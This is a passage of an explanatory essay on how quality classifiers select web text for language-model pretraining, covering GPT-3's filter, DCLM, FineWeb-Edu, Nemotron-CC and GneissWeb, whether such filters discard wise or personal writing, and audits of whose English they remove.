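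The exponent also reflects a preference. OpenAI chose 9 to match the distribution of the classifier's scores on WebText, so Reddit users' links helped determine both what counted as good text and how strict the filter was. When EleutherAI reused the rule for *The Pile* (2021), it chose an exponent of 3, which kept 24% of the material instead of the 6% that 9 would have kept. For a page scoring 0.6, lowering the exponent from 9 to 3 raises the chance of selection from 4.8% to 36%.

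Filtering cut OpenAI's Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI applied the same preference again in the training mix by adding reference corpora directly and repeating some of them. GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

### Classifiers in current use

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a classifier that used different examples of good text to choose pages for DCLM-Baseline. The developers built it with fastText, a program that sorts text by its words and short phrases, and trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages that had already passed some basic rules. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers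 kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. A page therefore scores well if its wording resembles an answer to somebody's question, which may suit the fisherman better than a comparison with Wikipedia would.

Hugging Face instead asked a language model for its judgement. Penedo and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, 460,000 web pages and told it to grade their value for teaching from primary school to grade school. The model started at 0 and added a point for each level that a page reached:

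1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also has advertisements or other irrelevant material.
2. It deals with matters relevant to education but doesn't fit educational standards closely. It may be superficial, disorganised or incoherent.
3. It is suitable for educational use, introduces key concepts from school curricula and is coherent, though it may be incomplete.
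4. It is highly useful for teaching at or below grade-school level and has a clear, consistent style, like a textbook chapter or a tutorial with exercises.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at these levels, with detailed reasoning and easy prose, and contains nothing complex or unrelated to education.

Llama also had to justify each grade in up to 100 words. Grading all of FineWeb with a model that large would have been very expensive, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller one to imitate Llama's grading. The small model turns a page into a list of numbers representing its content and predicts a grade from them. They trained it on 410,000 of the graded pages and used the other 50,000 to check it. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages whose predicted grade rounds to 3 or more. At that cutoff, the small model scored 82% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages.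 Since Penedo and colleagues treated Llama's grades as correct, this score measures how well the small model imitates Llama.

Penedo and colleagues chose the school-level standard because they did not want the model to favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. But the standard introduced a preference for some subjects over others. The filtered corpus has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. The fisherman's page might earn two points for useful but loosely organised information. It would probably miss the third, which depends on school curricula, because few of them cover how to walk on sea ice.

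People may also grade more harshly than the model does. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three master's students grade each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a newer Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most when a model rewrote them, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

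A grading scale can also fail when curators apply it to another language. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, also used a language model to grade pages and at first kept those graded 3 or higher. It then checked the discarded pages graded 2, found that most were genuine news, recipes, stock-market reports and other articles, and lowered the cutoff to 2.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) combines the DCLM classifier with two educational classifiers trained on grades from two different language models. Each classifier ranks all the pages and divides them into 20 groups of about equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. If the educational classifiers put the fisherman's page in groups 5 and 6 and the DCLM classifier puts it in group 14, the page scores 14. A page therefore needs a high ranking from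 only one classifier, and Su and colleagues found that combining the classifiers this way selected a larger and more varied set of high-scoring text.

Su and colleagues tested whether a higher score meant better training text. For each of the 20 scores, they continued training a partly trained model on a mix in which 34% of the text had that score. They averaged each model's results on nine tests and used the averages to sort the scores into five quality levels. The top level contains only pages scoring 19, and the fisherman's 14 would fall in the middle level. They also found that older counting rules and a perplexity filter together removed 18% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, so they stopped applying those filters to high-scoring pages.

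Nvidia used a language model to rewrite the pages in the lowest level in the style of Wikipedia instead of discarding them, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. If the fisherman's page had been in that level, its facts about ice might have reached a model, but its Newfoundland English probably would not have.

To build IBM's GneissWeb filter, Gohari and colleagues combined the DCLM classifier with a readability formula and a classifier of their own, whose positive examples were mostly textbooks, stories and articles written by a language model. The formula adds a page's total word count to its number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides by the number of sentences. A 20-word sentence with eight short words scores 28, and lower scores mean easier reading for people who learned English as a foreign language. Scientific and medical pages tend to score as difficult,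 so IBM sets separate limits for different subjects. These limits protect technical writing, but the formula can still penalize storytellers who use long sentences.

### How benchmarks pick the winner

Developers usually choose a filter by training identical small models on each filtered corpus and comparing their benchmark scores. For most filter comparisons, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens. They trained two models on different random samples of each candidate corpus and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance. They trained more than 70 models across all their experiments.

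They relied on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts and their use |
| PIQA | Practical knowledge of physical objects and tasks |
| SIQA | Understanding of social situations |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word such as "it" refers to |
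| ARC | School science questions |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects |

Penedo and colleagues chose tests on which small models gave stable scores, improved steadily during training and did better than guessing. These requirements are sensible for an experiment, but they favour abilities that small models can show. A test of judgement on sea ice would be excluded if small models could only guess the answers. PIQA comes closest to the fisherman's kind of knowledge, but it is only one of eight tests. A cutoff that raises scores on some tests can also lower them on others, so Penedo and colleagues chose 3 as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning and others such as HellaSwag.

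DCLM used a broader set of 53 tasks but compared filters mainly on 22 that gave reliable results for small models. It rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. The rescaled score is (a − g) / (1 − g), where a is the accuracy and g is the accuracy from guessing, so 62.5% on a four-choice test becomes 0.5. DCLM reports the average of these scores multiplied by 100.

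By this measure, models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 when the developers used only basic rules and duplicate removal. Perplexity filtering raised the score to 29.0, and the fastText classifier raised it to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6. Keeping the 20% of pages with the best link scores gave 26.1, worse than not ranking the pages. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

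Changing only the examples of good text made a larger difference. With the same 10% cutoff, models of about 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 when the fastText filter was trained on Wikipedia, 37.5 with a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, and 41.0 with the instructions and Reddit explanations. One possible reason is that many benchmarks consist of questions, and the examples that led to the highest score consist largely of answers. If so, the choice of benchmarks helped determine which examples defined good text.

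Tests on small models may not identify the best filter for large ones. The DCLM team compared ten methods at several model sizes. Results from its smallest models, with 412 million parameters, had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 7 billion, and results at 2.8 billion had a correlation of 0.98. But these comparisons gave every model about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes experiments that also varied the length of training. On a pool of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered subsets, after many passes over the same pages. The pool was tiny by current standards, and the experiment mainly measured how well models predicted text. Even so, the filter that does best in a short test may not do best in a long training run, particularly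 if developers are running out of new text.

### What the leading laboratories have disclosed

Outsiders can examine the filters above because their makers published them. Hugging Face released its grading instructions and classifier, and Nvidia released its classifiers. The published recipe for Olmo 3, by Ettinger and colleagues, largely follows the DCLM team's counting rules. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Meta's Llama 3 among the models that rely on classifier filtering. But Gohari and colleagues noted in February 2025 that the training data for Llama 3 and other leading models was still closed, and that there was little information about how developers had made it.

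Anthropic and OpenAI described their filtering only briefly in 2026. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but it doesn't explain what the classifiers learned from or how strict they are. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, published under the EU's AI Act, describes audio and video material "filtered for quality and safety" without explaining how OpenAI measured quality. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI attributes part of the model's improved alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) to "the composition of our pre-training data". OpenAI evidently treats the choice of text as a way to shape how a model behaves, as well as what it knows.

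OpenAI's 2020 appendix named the reference corpora, the type of classifier and the sampling rule. Gururangan and colleagues built a working copy of the filter from those details and tested it on other people's writing. These 2026 statements don't give enough detail for anyone to do the same.

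## Do quality filters reward fluent prose over wisdom?

People who say that quality filters reward fluent prose over wisdom may mean that polishing a page raises its score more than making it wiser does. They may also, or instead, mean that wise pages are less likely than other pages to get through the filter.

A filter that rewards fluent prose and ignores wisdom could lower, preserve or raise the share of wise pages in a corpus, depending on how well written those pages are compared with the rest. Suppose that 5% of the pages in a pool are wise, by some agreed standard, and that the filter keeps 10% of the others. If it also keeps 10% of the wise pages, they still make up 5% of the result. If it keeps only 5% of them, perhaps because wise pages tend to be badly written, their share falls to 2.6%. If it keeps 20%, perhaps because wise people tend to write well, their share rises to 9.5%.

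### What would make a text wise

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems. A problem is intractable when analysis alone can't settle it, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or the situation is far outside anyone's experience. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, but they conflict here, and the cardiologist needs wisdom to see which one suits this patient.

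Johnson, Karimi and colleagues call this kind of skill perspectival metacognition, the ability to manage and combine different views of a situation, including one's own. It includes:

- intellectual humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge and admitting them
- context adaptability: noticing what makes a situation like or unlike others
- perspective seeking: drawing on other people's views
- viewpoint balancing: recognising conflicting interests and taking them all into account
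- scenario flexibility: considering several ways in which events could unfold

Most theories of wisdom also include concern for other people. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* combines the views of many researchers in a model whose other main component is moral aspirations.

These theories describe people, but a text can show the same features. Imagine two pages about crossing sea ice. One gives the safe load for each thickness in clear textbook prose. On the other, the Newfoundland fisherman explains that thickness misled even careful people one spring, that a current runs under the ice near the point, and that a newcomer should ask whoever crossed that morning. Whatever his spelling is like, the fisherman admits a limit, pays attention to context and defers to people with fresher knowledge.

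Software can detect fluency much more easily than these features. Fluent text uses common sequences of words, which a perplexity score can detect. A program can also count phrases such as "I may be wrong", but doubting a well-established fact isn't wise. To judge whether a doubt is reasonable, a grader has to know how certain the matter is.

The grading instructions for FineWeb-Edu don't cover this kind of judgement. Four of the five levels mention organisation, coherence or writing style, but none of the five mentions uncertainty, conflicting views or the limits of the writer's knowledge. The top level also rules out complex content. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues write that "if we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," because every problem would have a correct answer. A filter that selects textbook-like pages could therefore favour pages about the problems that require the least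 wisdom.

The small classifier that imitates those grades may also miss much of a long page. It can process at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. Unless a curator scores a page in pieces, the score for an essay that argues for one side and weighs the other near the end would reflect only its opening.

### GPT-3's filter and three human standards

None of the studies described here compares a filter's scores with ratings of wisdom. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores from their copy of GPT-3's filter with essay grades, literary prizes and the reliability of news outlets.

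For news, the researchers scored about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores had almost the same distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, gave a p-value of 0.085, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. This doesn't prove that the distributions are identical, but with this many articles a large difference is unlikely. If the test covered all of them, the share of articles below any given score differed by at most about 2 percentage points between the two groups.

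This result is unsurprising, because the filter weighs only words, and unreliable outlets can use much the same words as reliable ones. The ratings also apply to whole outlets, so some articles from unreliable outlets were probably accurate.

The essays came from the TOEFL, an English test for people with other first languages. Across 12,100 essays, the filter's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the examiners' grades, so grades accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more. After allowing for grades, essays on whether advertisements make products seem much better than they really are scored 69 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Essays with high grades scored about 8 points above those with low grades, and neither group differed significantly from the essays in between. The travel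 essays tended to draw on personal experience, which may have lowered their scores, though the advertising essays may also have used more of the vocabulary of news.

The filter gave high scores to Pulitzer Prize-winning novels and non-fiction, but it scored prize-winning poetry and plays lower than a collection of self-published novels that Gururangan and colleagues describe as fan fiction. Verse and stage dialogue look unlike most of the articles and books used to train the filter.

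Gururangan and colleagues point out that these standards have their own biases, citing a 2016 study that found 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918 had gone to men. The standards are also poor substitutes for wisdom, since a reliable newspaper can be shallow and TOEFL examiners grade English. A filter could agree with all three standards and still remove most wise pages. Still, the comparison shows that a high score from this filter, a copy of a 2020 design, is not a sign of general merit.

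### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style more directly. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Then they scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two educational classifiers that Nvidia used for Nemotron-CC.

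| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that reached a cutoff of 3 only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the table uses the 6% from the detailed results. An average rise of 0.3 points is small, and most of the pages would fail in either style. But 6% is large compared with the share that passes anyway, since FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb's text.

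Some individual pages changed much more. A review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a passing score. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79, although the poem stayed the same. A worksheet on binary code, which already read like teaching material, barely changed from 4.17. In a separate test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

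The model changed some of the content, for example by ending the worksheet with a recommendation to educators that has no direct equivalent in the original. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and treat their figures as approximate. Some of the rise may also be deserved, because a clearer page is easier to teach from. The students who graded pages for the same paper were harsher than a language model, but their grades don't show whether people would also prefer the Wikipedia style.

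The experiment shows that changing a page's style can raise its score, which supports half of the claim about scores. To test the other half, researchers would have to make pages wiser without changing their style and measure how much the scores changed.

### Testimony, stories and practical knowledge

In the Wikipedia version of the tea review, "I" became "a user". This does little harm to a tea review, but changing the style of first-person testimony can remove some of its content. If "I went through the ice off the point in March" on the fisherman's page became "accidents have occurred in the area", readers would no longer know who saw what, or when, which they need to know to decide how far to trust the warning.

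Older and newer filters both seem to disfavour this kind of writing. Gururangan and colleagues found that opinion articles from high-school newspapers scored about 5 points lower on GPT-3's filter if they contained words such as "I" or "you", after allowing for topic and length. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how two current filters change the mix of writing. They sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats and 24 topics, then used each filter to select the highest-scoring pages, about 29 billion tokens. The table gives the share of text in five of the formats.

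| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Essays, memoirs and other professional non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter was about six times as likely to keep text from a knowledge article as text from a personal blog. The DCLM filter, which was trained partly on popular explanations from Reddit, slightly increased the share of blogs and increased the share of comments by half. Only some quality filters, then, strongly favor encyclopedic writing.

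Blogs and comments matter here because people use them to tell stories about their own lives. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, trained classifiers to rate 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of more than three trillion tokens. One feature was how far a passage presents events from a particular person's point of view. Personal blogs, comment sections and creative writing scored high on this feature. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a collection of older books, scored high on both this feature and conflict, while Wikipedia scored low on both.

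Johnson, Karimi and colleagues describe storytelling as one way people reason when they can't calculate an answer. For example, a political consultant who imagines how a candidate might lose builds a story from past campaigns. A filter that halves the share of comments probably removes many worked examples of judgement, along with a lot of idle chatter. But the Dolma study did not rate whether any story was wise or test how stories in the training data affect a model.

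Filters can also exclude text from oral traditions. Grossmann and Weststrate's review of wisdom research, *Navigating the Unknown*, lists exemplary people, stories, proverbs and maxims among the cultural tools that suggest how to act. Many of these stories and sayings are short or repetitive, which makes them easy to remember, but counting rules penalise both qualities. The fisherman's ballad failed Gopher's limit on repeated lines. A page listing sayings such as "look before you leap", one per line, would fail FineWeb's rule against short lines.

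Johnson, Karimi and colleagues point out that "look before you leap" contradicts "he who hesitates is lost", and the wisdom lies in knowing which to follow. Losing a list of proverbs might therefore not matter much. In an oral tradition, an elder may choose a saying to fit the listener and the occasion, and a transcript may not record why. Even a filter that kept every transcript would save only part of what the listener learned.

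Practical knowledge is more likely to pass a quality filter when someone writes it as instructions. The FineWeb-Edu filter nearly doubled the share of tutorials, which in this study include recipes and do-it-yourself guides. The fisherman might get a higher score for a page of numbered steps called "How to test sea ice". But numbered steps suit the parts of the job that need the least judgement, and the warning about the current might not fit into any of them.

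### Why filters might not remove wisdom

Good writing and wisdom often go together. The FineWeb-Edu filter doubled the share of professional essays and memoirs, quadrupled the share of text about history, and raised religion from 4.8% to 8.1% and literature from 4.9% to 5.9%. People have long looked for wisdom in all three subjects. Editing can also add some of the features that psychologists look for in wisdom, since a good editor asks what the other side would say. Much of the unpolished web consists of insults, boasts and advertisements. The main counterevidence is that the filter cut text about social life, which includes subjects such as dating, from 4.8% to 1.3%, and many of the problems that call for wisdom arise in people's dealings with one another.

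Explanatory text may also teach knowledge and reasoning that wisdom depends on. A cardiologist needs to know medicine to tell when a colleague's information matters. In tests by Wettig and colleagues on models with a billion parameters, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 30.3% to 34.3%. SIQA, which tests understanding of social situations, is probably the closest of their nine benchmarks to a test of wisdom. The SIQA score fell from 49.9% to 47.9% with the FineWeb-Edu filter but rose to 50.7% with the DCLM filter. Differences of a point or two between small models could easily be due to chance, and a multiple-choice test can't show how a model weighs a difficult decision.

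The benefit of the FineWeb-Edu filter may not depend much on good prose. Wettig and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen pages with roughly the same mix of topics and formats as the filter's selection. This gave 84% of the filter's average improvement on the nine benchmarks. The filter seems to help mainly by favouring certain subjects and formats, and much less by picking the best pages within each. For the DCLM filter the figure was only 35%, so that filter must be selecting for something else in individual pages.

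Developers who care only about benchmarks also have a reason to keep some personal writing. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compared models trained on different genres of web text and found that opinion writing, such as reviews and opinion blogs, was highly beneficial, while news gave poor results. Combining opinion writing with instructions and informative descriptions led to major improvements.

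The hardest problem for both sides of this argument is that there is no accepted measure of wisdom in a text. Wisdom is hard to measure even in people. *Navigating the Unknown* discusses the limits of asking people to rate themselves, and Smith, Dorfman and colleagues write in *Wisdom Reconsidered* that a basic assumption of the field, that the features of wisdom reflect one underlying trait, remains largely untested. If humility and balancing viewpoints are separate skills, a single wisdom score for a web page would be misleading.

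Without a measure of wisdom, neither critics nor developers can show whether filters remove it or keep it. The studies above show that several filters respond strongly to topic, format and style, but not how often those filters keep wise pages.

### How to measure lost wisdom

Researchers could test this by starting with web pages that haven't been through a quality filter. A panel would give each page separate ratings for humility, attention to context and the other features, and would check its facts. The panel should include people who know the subject and people from the community where the page was written. For example, a fisherman would notice wrong advice about the current in his own bay that a graduate student might miss.

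Wise pages may be rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one page in a hundred is wise and a filter keeps a tenth of those, a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain about 100 wise pages, and only about ten would pass. A language model could pick out likely candidates for the panel to read. *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers used language models with written criteria to grade essays and to assess complex reasoning in shorter texts. The panel should also read a random selection of the pages the model rejected, in case the model, like the filters, favors polished prose.

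To test the claim about the corpus, the researchers could then run several filters and compare the pass rates of wise pages and other pages on the same topics. To test the claim about scores, editors could write four versions of each of several hundred pages: polished and unpolished, each with and without the passages that weigh doubts and other views. If adding polish changed the scores and adding those passages did not, the claim would hold for those filters.

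A difference in pass rates would still not show that models lose anything. To test that, the researchers could continue training three copies of a partly trained model on the same amount of text. The first copy would get only the filter's usual selection. For the second, rejected pages that the panel had rated as wise would replace part of that selection. The third would instead get the same number of rejected pages that the panel had not rated as wise, matched to these in topic and style. Johnson, Ash and colleagues suggest a similar experiment that would vary the mix of training text and measure the effect on a model's storytelling.

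The researchers could test the models by adapting a method that psychologists use with people. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues propose giving AI systems new, detailed dilemmas, asking them to reflect on what to do next, and having people score the reasoning against preset criteria. Before scoring, an editor should put all the answers into the same plain style, because human judges may also mistake fluency for wisdom. If the copy trained on wise pages reasoned better than the copy trained on the matched pages, the filter had been removing something useful. If the two did equally well, the wise pages may have added nothing that the model had not already learned from the polished ones.

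## Whose English do quality filters remove?

Researchers need to know who wrote each page to find out whose writing a filter removes, but most web pages don't include that information. Three audits dealt with this problem in different ways. Gururangan and colleagues scored articles from American high-school newspapers and looked up what kind of place each school was in. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used the pages on which website owners describe themselves. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used software that detects African American Language. All three test the claim that filters remove text by identifiable groups, but only *Data Caricatures* is about a dialect.

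Gururangan and colleagues connect their results to language ideology, sociolinguists' term for unspoken beliefs about which ways of speaking or writing are correct or valuable. A teacher who marks "he be driving" as a mistake may be acting on such a belief, since the phrase follows a rule of African American Language and means that he drives regularly. A curator who trains a filter to prefer Wikipedia also acts on such a belief, perhaps without noticing. The researchers argue that nobody can build a corpus without doing so, and they therefore ask curators to document and justify their choices.

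Finding out whose text a quality filter removes takes measurement, because plausible guesses can be wrong. Ziems and colleagues write that filtering by resemblance to Wikipedia will mainly keep Standard American English, in the third person and a neutral tone. But Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared American and British spellings in six corpora and found that the American share was 73% on Wikipedia, lower than in the web corpora C4 (75%) and RefinedWeb (77%). Making a corpus more like Wikipedia would therefore probably not make its spelling more American. These counts don't test a filter directly, and both web corpora had already been through some filtering.

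### High-school newspapers

Student newspapers suit this kind of audit because the writers are close in age and write in the same genre but live in very different places. Gururangan and colleagues collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 American schools whose newspapers used the same website template. They kept articles that high schools had published between 2010 and 2019 and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with some in every state.

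They scored the articles with their copy of GPT-3's filter and averaged the scores by school. Scores tended to be higher where more adults had degrees (a correlation of 0.30) and where homes cost more (0.27). Scores tended to be lower in more rural counties (−0.30) and in counties where the Republican candidate won a larger share of the 2016 vote (−0.33).

These traits overlap, so the researchers ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each trait with the others held constant. The table gives the significant results on the filter's 0-to-1 scale.

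| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County wholly rural instead of wholly urban | −0.069 |
| All local adults have degrees instead of none | +0.059 |
| Public school instead of private | +0.015 |
| Local home values twice as high | +0.010 |
| Twice as many students | +0.006 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up when they coincide. Compare a school in a wholly rural county with one in a wholly urban county, where the share of graduates is 50 percentage points higher and homes cost four times as much (two doublings):

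0.069 + (0.5 × 0.059) + (2 × 0.010) ≈ 0.12

If the rural school's articles scored 0.30 and the urban school's 0.42, GPT-3's sampling rule would keep about 0.8% of the rural articles and 1.6% of the urban ones, so an urban article would be nearly twice as likely to enter the corpus. These two schools are an extreme pair. The calculation also assumes that every article gets its school's average score, but real articles vary widely. Together, the traits in the regression explain only 14% of the variation in schools' averages.

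The data don't show which trait matters most, because rural counties also tend to vote Republican. The Republican vote had the strongest simple correlation, but the researchers left it out of their main regression. When they added it, rural population and home values were no longer significant. They considered wealth and geography a more plausible explanation for students' writing than parents' politics. The total gap is nearly the same either way. If the rural county in the example also votes 40 points more Republican, the coefficients that include the vote give a gap of about 0.11.

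In another version, the researchers added the racial make-up of each school and found no significant association between the share of Black students and the score. This is weak evidence about African American Language, because students may write quite differently in a school newspaper from how they speak at home.

Subject matter affected scores more than place did. Among 10,000 opinion articles, an article entirely about Donald Trump and presidential elections scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than one about food, after allowing for length and pronouns. Sport added 25 points, and doubling an article's length added 9. A graduating senior's article that recommended coffee and told younger students to turn in their work scored 0.1, while a news article about the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 99.

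The regression on schools did not control for topic, so the filter may be responding to what students write about or to how they write. Schools in wealthy cities may run more articles on national politics, or their students may write more like professional journalists on any subject. The rural school loses articles either way, but the remedy would differ. A curator could correct for topic by choosing pages separately within each subject, but that would not help students whose articles were removed because of their style.

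In this audit, Gururangan and colleagues compared school newspapers by location and did not record which variety of English the writers used. Later writers still sometimes treat it as evidence about dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that filters disproportionately classify non-standard varieties as low quality. The audit's sample leaves out schools without a newspaper website, and probably the richest schools, which may have their own publishing systems. Gururangan and colleagues expected the same trends to continue in a wider sample, but called this speculation.

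### Websites whose owners describe themselves

Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for sites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. They took one other page at random from each site. They used software to extract information from the "about" pages: the site's main topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the owner's social roles (such as "photographer" or "mother") and the country. They then ran ten filters on the random pages, comprising five quality filters that use a trained model, Gopher's set of counting rules and four language-identification programs.

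The filters score pages on different scales, so for each filter the researchers simulated keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages and, separately, removing only the bottom tenth. A filter with no preference among topics would keep about 10% of each topic's pages in the first simulation and remove about 10% in the second. The table shows which topics did best and worst with each of the five model-based quality filters.

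| What the filter learned from | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (GPT-3's design) | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Reddit links | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and repair, 22% |
| Wikipedia, using perplexity | Law, 24% | Fashion, 24% |

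These filters select largely by topic. The one with GPT-3's design scored news sites almost a full standard deviation higher than cleaning and repair services, in a regression that controlled for length, region and type of owner. Doubling a page's length added 0.14 standard deviations, and belonging to an individual instead of an organisation added 0.12.

The scoring method mattered as well as the reference corpus. Two of the filters were trained on Wikipedia, one as a classifier and the other as a perplexity model, but their rankings of the 50 topics correlated at only 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking correlated much more closely with that of fastText's language identifier (0.86). Many of the pages that scored low as English were lists of product names and specifications, and some had probably relied on pictures. A text filter doesn't process images, so it scores a photographer's site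 by the captions.

Differences between occupations mostly followed the same topics. The classifier with GPT-3's design put 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' pages in the top tenth, and 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages in the bottom tenth. The classifier trained on Wikipedia put 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" in the bottom tenth, and the one trained on pages Wikipedia cites put 25% of quilters' pages there.

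Lucy and colleagues also compared the scores with survey ratings of each occupation's prestige. Lower-prestige occupations scored slightly worse on all five model-based quality filters, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. Prestige therefore accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation between occupations. Pay was significantly related to scores from only two of the six filters, the perplexity model and Gopher's rules.

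When pages used more of the vocabulary of their owners' occupations, those from the favoured occupations scored even higher, while those from the lowest-scoring occupations scored the same or lower. If fishermen are among the lowest-scoring, the Newfoundland fisherman can't raise his score by using more of his trade's words for ice.

The researchers had predicted that organisations would do better than individuals, because they can pay for editing, but individuals did better. Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages, and GPT-3's design put 15% of individuals' pages in the top tenth but only 8% of organisations'. Part of the reason is topic, since organisations run most of the online shops. But organisations' pages were also shorter and more repetitive than individuals' pages on the same topics. Individuals' advantage may not hold for newer filters.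 The FineWeb-Edu filter, which reduces the share of personal blogs, was not among the ten filters tested.

The quality classifiers also didn't favour rich English-speaking countries in any simple way. After allowing for topic and length, an American site scored about 0.06 standard deviations lower than a typical Asian one on the classifier that followed GPT-3's design, a negligible difference. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product (GDP) once they left out China, which has a huge economy and very low scores. However, they used total GDP, which reflects a country's size as much as its wealth; India's is larger than Switzerland's. The result therefore doesn't rule out a disadvantage for people in poor countries.

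Language identification put Asian sites at a disadvantage. One program, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many Eastern Asian sites belonged to manufacturers, and manufacturing pages scored poorly. But after the researchers allowed for topic and length, all four programs still gave Asia the lowest scores of any region. The programs sometimes mistook English text full of local names for another language. Other pages used two languages, such as English and Chinese, and a program that expects one language per page may reject them entirely. The audit probably understates this problem, because it included only pages that fastText had already rated as more likely English than not.

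Curators usually apply several filters in a row, but Lucy and colleagues tested each one alone. They also chose not to infer race or gender, which people seldom state on these pages. Their study isn't fully independent of the newspaper audit, since Gururangan worked on both and four of the ten filters reuse the same design and code.

### African American Language

Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American Language with a classifier that other researchers had built from tweets. For the largest corpora, they searched a sample. The table shows, for six of the corpora, the share of documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language.

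| Corpus | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool of web text | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so the educational filter cut the detected share by a factor of about 30. This is by far the largest difference in the three audits, but the classifier makes so many mistakes that the figure is hard to interpret.

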